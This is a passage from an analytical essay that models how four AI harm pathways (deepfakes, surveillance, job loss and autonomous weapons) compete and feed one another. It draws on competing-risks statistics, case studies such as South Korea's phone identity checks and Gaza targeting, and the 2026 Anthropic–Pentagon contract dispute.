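The pathways may affect each other, or one cause may make all of them worse. A common cause that raises every rate by the same proportion makes an early first crossing more likely, but doesn't change which pathway is likely to cross first. For example, if a war between great powers doubled all four of the original rates, each pathway's share would stay the same, but the chance of a crossing within five years would rise from 22.1 to 39.3 per cent, the same as the chance over ten years at the original rates.

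The formula still works if the pathways are linked, as long as each rate describes a world in which no pathway has crossed the threshold yet. But policymakers also want to know how much safer the world would be without one of the pathways, and that depends on the links. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks* that it is impossible to tell from data on first events alone whether the risks are linked, because any record of when first events happened and what caused them could also have been produced by some set of unlinked risks. A model that assumes no links can therefore fit the data perfectly and still be wrong.

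Suppose that, among thousands of societies like ours, half are fragile, with pathway rates that add up to 8 per cent a year, and half are sturdy, with rates that add up to 2 per cent. Nobody can tell which are which. The average rate starts at 5 per cent, but fragile societies tend to suffer a crossing sooner, so after 20 years the average among societies with no crossing is only 3.4 per cent. An observer would see exactly the same pattern if all the societies were alike and four unlinked pathways were each becoming safer.

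The two explanations give different estimates of what would happen if one pathway were removed. If autonomous weapons had accounted for 40 per cent of the danger and then disappeared, the chance of another pathway crossing the threshold for civilisational harm within 20 years would be about 42 per cent in the mixture of fragile and sturdy societies, and about 39 per cent if the pathways were unlinked.

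The gap is small here, but it can be much larger. Tsiatis gives an invented example of two diseases in which the longer an animal avoids one, the greater its risk from the other. If scientists eliminated the second disease, 37 per cent of the animals would survive the first to age 10. An analyst with perfect data who wrongly assumed that the diseases were unlinked would calculate 14 per cent. With a stronger link, the true figure would still be 37 per cent, but the analyst would calculate less than 1 per cent.

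Statisticians have found partial ways around the problem. James Heckman and Bo Honoré, in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989), showed that under certain conditions, data on other characteristics of each case can reveal how the risks are linked. Another method uses something that affects only one of the risks. For example, strict redundancy laws might slow job losses without affecting drones. Researchers disagree about whether data can test such assumptions. According to *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026), any assumption that narrows the possibilities is untestable. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) offers a test that can expose some false assumptions, though passing it doesn't prove an assumption true.

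These methods all need many recorded first events, but humanity has only one history, and none of the four pathways has clearly crossed its threshold yet. Better statistics can't make up for the missing data, so researchers have to look for links between the pathways directly, for instance by studying whether mass unemployment makes people accept more surveillance.

### Dates and thresholds

The formula also assumes that each crossing has a date. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2007) describes models in which a patient's health or a machine's strength declines unseen until it reaches a critical level. Such models fit lost trust or falling wages better than a model of sudden accidents does. But everyone can see when a machine breaks, even if the wear was hidden, while a society that could no longer agree on facts might not agree that it had lost this ability.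 If historians dated the loss anywhere from 2031 to 2037, and autonomous weapons caused a disastrous war in 2034, nobody could say which came first.

The choice of threshold can also decide the order. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that damage from deepfakes is already at 20 points and rises by 2 a year, while damage from labour collapse starts at zero and rises by 5 a year. Labour collapse would then come first only if the threshold were above about 33 points.

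| Threshold | Deepfakes reach it after | Labour collapse reaches it after | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 5 years | 6 years | Deepfakes |
| 60 points | 20 years | 12 years | Labour collapse |

If the threshold for civilisational harm is above about 33 points, labour collapse reaches it first. People who say deepfakes come first and people who say labour collapse does could both be right about how the damage will grow, and disagree only about how severe it must be to count as civilisational harm.

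The threshold also matters for sudden disasters. If deaths from autonomous weapons followed the pattern that Aaron Clauset found in wars, raising the threshold for weapons from 1 million to 100 million deaths would cut the rate of such disasters to a tenth. In the original example, the rate would fall from 2 to 0.2 per cent, and weapons would go from the most likely to come first to the least likely. Surveillance would then be the most likely, at 47 per cent.

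The Delphi experts gave a 21 per cent chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks within five years, which is equivalent to a rate of about 4.7 per cent a year. Survey rates like this can't directly replace the invented ones, because the survey's categories overlap and their rates can't simply be added together. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that experts can picture catastrophic harm more easily for security threats than for gradual social and economic change. If so, the survey's rates would be biased towards weapons even without the overlap.

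### Something else, or nothing

The calculation has only four entries, so it leaves out every other disaster that could come first. It omits infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, which the forecasting panel named most often. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a sudden loss of control over AI. A pandemic or nuclear war could also happen without AI. All of these belong in a fifth entry for everything else. If its rate were 3 per cent and the other four kept their original rates, it would come first in 37.5 per cent of futures, and the figure for weapons would drop from 40 to 25 per cent. The order among the four would stay the same, but a disaster from the fifth entry would be more likely to come first than one from any other entry.

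Constant rates also assume that societies never adapt, so some pathway is certain to cross its threshold eventually. If people instead got better at managing all four dangers, and every rate halved every five years, there would be a 70 per cent chance that no pathway ever crossed its threshold. Autonomous weapons would still be the most likely to cross first, but the chance of that would be only 12 per cent.

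## How the pathways feed and check one another

If one pathway makes another more likely, preventing the first also reduces the danger from the second. Statistics on first events can't reveal such links, so the evidence has to come from particular laws, elections and wars. A link is documented if somebody has recorded activity on one pathway contributing to another, even weakly. It is plausible if each step has happened somewhere but nobody has traced one step to the next, and speculative if it needs technology or behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

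### Deepfakes and identity checks

When a voice or face no longer proves who someone is, banks, phone companies and governments look for other proof. Most alternatives collect more information about people who have done nothing wrong.

South Korea shows how phone fraud can lead a government to require biometric checks. Criminals there register phones under stolen names and use them for voice phishing, in which a caller pretends to be a bank, a prosecutor or a relative. The Korea Herald's *New phone sign-ups face tougher ID checks* puts losses at 1.3 trillion won ($848 million) in 2025. In December 2025 the government began testing face scans for new phone numbers, and it planned to make them compulsory in March. Biometric Update's *South Korea urged to review biometric mandate for mobile phone numbers* reports that the National Human Rights Commission objected that the plan had no clear legal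 basis and that anyone who refused a scan would also lose access to banking and public services. The commission added that criminals might get past the scan with a deepfake.

The government backed down from making facial recognition compulsory. Under the rule that took effect on 6 July 2026, customers can instead use a government identity app or a newly issued registration certificate. The science ministry says phone companies delete the face data straight after the match, according to The Korea Times' *Mobile phone activation rules tighten Monday with facial recognition option* (2026).

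This documents a link from impersonation to identity checks, but it is weaker evidence that deepfakes lead to them, since much voice phishing needs only a convincing caller with a script. By September, however, South Korea was planning a long-term policing strategy built on biometrics and digital identity. *South Korea plans AI crime strategy built on biometrics, digital identity* (Liang, 2026) listed deepfakes among the reasons.

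Other Asian governments have similar plans. Indonesia scheduled compulsory biometric checks for new SIM cards from July 2026, and Thailand has ordered phone companies to check that a live person is in front of the camera, according to Biometric Update's *South Korea to mandate face biometrics for new mobile numbers by 2026*. The Philippines, which already registers SIM cards, has drafted a rule that would require identity verification for every social media user. Three years after its SIM registration law passed, scam texts had fallen sharply but scam calls had risen by 225 per cent in a year, according to Biometric Update's *Philippines social media identity verification proposal draws rights criticism*.

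American proposals are narrower. The SCAM Act would make social media companies verify their advertisers, who are far fewer than their users, according to Biometric Update's *Bipartisan bill to tackle social media scam ads introduced in US Senate*. The NO FAKES Act, introduced in May 2026, would let people sue over realistic fakes of their voice or face, as Mondaq's *Trademark Law Alert* explains. *The NO FAKES Act Has a Hidden Provision*, from Conservative Ladies of America, an advocacy group that opposes the bill, points to a clause that would let complainants obtain a subpoena for the identity of whoever posted an alleged fake before any court had found a violation. Posters who contested a removal would have to sign in person before a notary. Copyright holders have had a similar subpoena power since 1998, so the clause is less novel than the group suggests, but copyright law doesn't require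 a notary.

Governments can also verify recordings instead of people. New rules in the European Union and California require AI companies to put markings or disclosures in generated content, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are forcing governments to rebuild digital trust*. A marking can show that a file is artificial without the government keeping a register of everyone who might have made it.

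These identity checks are more dangerous when their results are combined with other data. No check amounts to mass surveillance by itself, and a phone company that compares a face with a photograph and deletes both learns little it didn't already know. But once every phone number has a verified owner, a database of phone locations becomes a record of where named people go, and a later government could use it to track them without any more face scans.

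### Surveillance data and military targets

The link from surveillance to weapons has some of the strongest evidence. In 2014 Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency and the CIA, said "We kill people based on metadata", meaning records of who contacted whom, when and from where. (Hayden added that the agency did not use Americans' phone records for this.)

Israel's war in Gaza shows the same thing on a much larger scale. Intelligence officers told +972 that Lavender, the software behind the kill lists, drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and scored nearly all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. In August 2025 the Guardian and +972 reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had also stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Sources in the unit said officers had used the calls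 to prepare air strikes.

Scoring everybody requires data on everybody, so in this case mass surveillance also helped the army find targets it didn't already know about. The evidence comes mostly from anonymous officers, and Israel's military disputes parts of it. Because people approved the attacks, it documents a link from surveillance to AI-assisted targeting, while the further step to weapons that choose targets for themselves is only plausible. More data doesn't always improve targeting, since the attack on the school at Minab followed from an old record that nobody had corrected.

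Microsoft investigated and cut off the unit's access to some of its services in September 2025. The Guardian's sources said the unit was already planning by then to move the recordings to another company's servers.

### Job loss, votes and unrest

Most research on automation and politics concerns industrial robots. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that one more robot per 1,000 American workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that support for Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential election was higher in areas where employers had installed more robots, after allowing for trade and offshoring. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had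 not grown in the years just before the election.

Trump won each of these three states by less than one percentage point, and all three by about 78,000 votes combined, so almost anything with even a small effect on voters could have decided the result.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They measured each person's exposure to robots by estimating which job that person would probably have had before robots spread. A person's current job is a misleading measure, because somebody who has already lost a factory job to a robot may now work in a shop. People with more exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties.

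Losing income doesn't always push voters to the far right. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch examined more than 800 elections in 20 countries since 1870 and found that far-right parties gained about 30 per cent more votes after financial crises, but found no similar rise after ordinary recessions. Voters may react more strongly when they can blame somebody for the damage. If so, the political effect of AI job losses would depend partly on whether people blamed AI companies, immigrants or nobody.

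Voting for a radical party is also not unrest, and it can even help avoid unrest, because people who can remove a government have less reason to riot. The clearest evidence on riots comes from England in the 1830s. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth studied the attacks on threshing machines there and found that the machines were an important cause of riots. There was less rioting where workers could find other jobs, and more where the enclosure of common land had already made them poor.

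Unrest leads to more surveillance. Chinese police bought more facial recognition after local protests, and democracies have reacted in similar ways. The US Government Accountability Office found that six federal agencies had run facial recognition on images from the protests and riots that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. But the same protests led to restrictions on surveillance. Boston and Portland banned their own agencies from using facial recognition that year, and IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling it to the police, at least for a time.

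The chain from job loss to surveillance is plausible, and there is evidence for each half of it, but nobody has followed a single place from automation through unrest to new cameras. The chain would also work differently with AI, because robots mostly replaced factory workers in particular towns, while AI threatens the jobs of office workers across whole countries.

### Strikes, taxes and soldiers

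History supports the idea that workers' economic importance restrains rulers. Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig recorded who took part in opposition movements around the world between 1900 and 2006. Movements led by industrial workers were especially likely to bring democracy. These workers can stop production, and factories and unions make it easier for them to organise.

In a study of 113 countries, Michael Ross found that governments became more democratic when taxes were high compared with the services people received, but he found little sign that high taxes alone had this effect. This suggests that people demand a say when they get too little for their taxes. A state funded by AI could avoid such demands by keeping taxes low and services decent.

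Autonomous weapons could weaken people's bargaining power further. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies in the world wars also increased taxes on the rich much more than other countries, partly because voters thought it unfair to conscript the poor and spare the wealthy. Voters could not make that argument if machines replaced conscripts.

These studies document how workers, taxpayers and soldiers gained influence. The claim that people would lose it in the same way is speculative, because no country has yet replaced most of its workers or soldiers. People may also keep institutions that their grandparents won after the original reason for them has gone. Job loss could itself strengthen the demand for protection. In a study of 17 European countries, Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda found that workers whose jobs were easier to automate favoured redistribution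 more strongly.

### Fabricated evidence in wartime

Deepfakes have appeared in several wars, but none is known to have caused an attack. In March 2022 hackers put a deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky calling for surrender on a Ukrainian broadcaster's website. Ukraine's government had warned of such a fake two weeks earlier, Zelensky quickly posted a denial, and there are no reports of soldiers obeying the video. In June 2023 hackers broadcast a fake speech by Vladimir Putin on stations in Russian border regions. It announced a Ukrainian invasion, declared martial law and told people to evacuate, but no mass response is known.

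When a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread in May 2023, American share prices fell by about 0.3 per cent and recovered within minutes. A deepfake that spread during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was more worrying because both countries have nuclear weapons. It showed a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets repeated it, but the two countries agreed to a ceasefire within days.

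Even a fabricated text story has led a minister to make a nuclear threat. In December 2016 a website falsely reported that an Israeli politician had threatened to destroy Pakistan. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel had forgotten Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and the dispute went no further.

Thousands of people have a chance to spot a public fake, unlike one sent privately. Biometric Update reports that in 2025 an impostor used an AI-generated copy of the voice of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, to contact three foreign ministers and two American political figures. American officials said the attempts failed. A better copy sent during a real crisis could plausibly contribute to a decision to attack. The idea that a fake could start a major war on its own remains speculative, since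 governments can usually check it against radar and satellite data or by telephone.

John Twomey and colleagues collected 4,869 tweets about deepfakes from the first seven months of 2022. They found that much of the misinformation about the war in Ukraine consisted of people calling real media fake.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department involved both surveillance and autonomous weapons. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, always under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the department used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

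In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, for different reasons. Amodei argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with what AI can do. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's models are too unreliable, though Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Better models could therefore remove much of the objection to autonomous weapons while making surveillance more dangerous.

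The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. The department objected to a supplier having a say at all. Parnell called the department's request "simple, commonsense" and said that restrictions could endanger soldiers and operations, Common Dreams reported. The department has a serious democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and that the department's proposed contract wording made "virtually no progress" on the two limits, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

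On 24 February Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the department would label the company a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the war with Iran began the next day.

Two courts, applying different laws, have since disagreed about the label. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge noted that the entire official justification was a four-page memorandum, and that Anthropic had no hidden access to Claude once the department installed it. The department was free to choose another supplier, but not to impose such broad penalties.

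In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law concerns what a company does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that honestly enforcing openly stated restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

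On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

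Both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier that says no, not whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Refusal has had little visible effect on what the Pentagon can do. By September, 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

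The companies that took over have limits of their own. OpenAI says its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Google's agreement excludes similar uses unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". It isn't clear whether an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target would meet that standard. Several Google DeepMind staff have resigned over the company's military work.

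In this dispute, a single phrase in a contract could have removed the limits on both surveillance and autonomous weapons, because one general-purpose model can serve both. That doesn't show that either causes the other. A court could also weaken both limits by making it easier to punish suppliers who insist on any. War adds to the pressure, and in April the appeals court declined to suspend the label partly because it didn't want to manage the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

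### Links that reduce harm

Monitoring can catch the crimes that deepfakes make easier. The US Treasury said it had prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in fraud and improper payments in the year to September 2024, including $1 billion by using machine learning to find cheque fraud. Few of those cases would have involved deepfakes, but a bank can stop an unusual transfer however the customer was deceived. But this monitoring covers everybody's payments, so it can also expose people to surveillance.

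Stored data can also make fraud easier. In 2025 hackers stole SIM data on about 23 million customers of SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile company. A customer can replace a SIM card but not a face, which is why the Human Rights Commission worried about collecting biometrics. Identity checks reduce impersonation overall only if they prevent more of it than the stored data enables.

Suppose 100 cases of impersonation lead to new data collection, and leaks of that data make 15 more cases possible. Those lead to about two more, and so on, until the total levels off at

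100 ÷ (1 − 0.15) = about 118

If every 100 cases led to 80 more, an initial 100 would lead to a total of 500. The total would grow without limit only if every 100 cases led to at least 100 more. If, for every 100 cases, the leaks allowed 15 more and the checks prevented 20, the total would fall to about 95. Two pathways can therefore feed each other for decades without growing out of control, and a diagram of the links between them is of little use unless someone has measured how strong those links are.

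Early harm can also lead to limits before the worst happens. The Philippines blocked Grok over its sexualised images and restored access after a commitment to remove the image tools, Biometric Update reported. In May 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent and gave platforms a year to set up a process to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. This restraining effect is documented, although American surveillance law has changed far more slowly.

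Distrust protects people from propaganda but also makes them doubt accurate news. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media-literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants became less likely to believe both false and true claims. When most news is accurate, the harm outweighs the benefit. If 95 of every 100 stories are true and distrust makes a reader reject one in ten at random, the reader rejects, on average, half a false story and nine and a half true ones. Distrust may be more useful in a military crisis, where an officer who refuses to act on a single unconfirmed video could prevent a war.

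### Common causes

Two pathways can grow together without affecting each other if something else, most obviously competition, drives both. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave races between AI developers or states an average 16.6 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030. Companies automate jobs sooner when they fear their rivals, and governments loosen the rules for weapons and intelligence gathering for the same reason. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone company Draganfly, told Dennis that it would be "absolutely irresponsible" not to push the limits of military AI, because America's adversaries are doing so.

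The falling price of AI is another shared cause, since it makes it easier to clone a voice, read a million messages and replace a call centre.

Deepfake fraud and state surveillance can look linked when they only share a cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI is cheap and widespread in half the world's countries. Each of those countries has a 60 per cent chance of a wave of deepfake fraud in a given year, and the same chance of a new surveillance programme. In the other half, both chances are 20 per cent. Neither event affects the other, but they would still tend to occur in the same countries because both are more likely where AI is widespread.

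| | Countries with a fraud wave | Countries without one |
|---|---|---|
| Share that start a surveillance programme | 50% | 33% |

Fraud and surveillance appear together in this table because the fraud waves happen mostly in countries with cheap AI, which are also the ones that start surveillance programmes. If police stopped all the fraud, there would be just as much surveillance.

The best way to tell a causal link from a common cause is to find something that directly affects only one side, as the weather did in the study of Chinese protests. Official reasons are weaker evidence. South Korea's ministry says it introduced face checks because of phone fraud, and the large losses make that believable, but a government that wanted more data anyway could give the same reason. One test is whether the measure fits the stated problem. Checking the owner of a new phone line fits phone fraud fairly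 well, whereas registering every social media user collects far more data than most scam investigations would need.

### The pairs compared

There is less evidence for the remaining pairs. Digital copies could replace actors, although their union went on strike in 2023 and won rules on consent and pay. Employers can use monitoring against unions, and in 2020 Business Insider reported that the supermarket chain Whole Foods had scored its stores by how likely their staff were to unionise. People who lose their jobs could be drawn into fraud. The United Nations estimated in 2023 that criminals were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar to carry out online scams, and many of the victims had answered fake job adverts.

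Governments also use military technology at home. During the protests of 2020, American border officers flew an unarmed Predator drone over Minneapolis, though a pilot controlled it from the ground. The link from job loss to weapons is the least certain. A government that expected riots and doubted its soldiers' loyalty would have a reason to buy autonomous weapons, but no government is known to have bought them for that reason.

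| From | To | How one feeds the other | Evidence | What weakens the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Surveillance | Impersonation leads to identity checks | Documented, though often for fraud in general | Privacy bodies; marking files instead of people |
| Deepfakes | Autonomous weapons | A fake attack or order triggers a real response | Plausible | Advance warnings, independent checks |
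| Deepfakes | Labour collapse | Digital copies replace performers | Plausible, on a small scale | Union agreements |
| Surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Data on whole populations supply targets | Documented for targets that people approve | Leaks, suppliers that withdraw |
| Surveillance | Deepfakes | Stolen data help impostors | Plausible | Deleting data; monitoring that catches fraud |
| Surveillance | Labour collapse | Monitoring weakens unions and protest | Plausible | Labour law |
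| Labour collapse | Surveillance | Job loss causes unrest, and police buy more tools | Plausible, with evidence for each half | Elections, new jobs, bans on facial recognition |
| Labour collapse | Deepfakes | People without work end up in fraud | Plausible | Income support |
| Labour collapse | Autonomous weapons | Rulers replace soldiers they don't trust | Speculative | Courts and legislatures |
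| Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Military drones and software move to police | Plausible | Limits on domestic use |
| Autonomous weapons | Deepfakes | More wars create more demand for fakes | Plausible | Fast public corrections |
| Autonomous weapons | Labour collapse | Rulers no longer need soldiers' consent | Speculative | Voting rights that don't depend on service |

Deepfakes and surveillance each have one documented effect that increases harm from another pathway. Surveillance has the most documented effects if the count includes those that reduce harm, because monitoring payments also stops fraud. Labour collapse has no documented effects on the other pathways, partly because it hasn't happened and researchers can study only smaller job losses.
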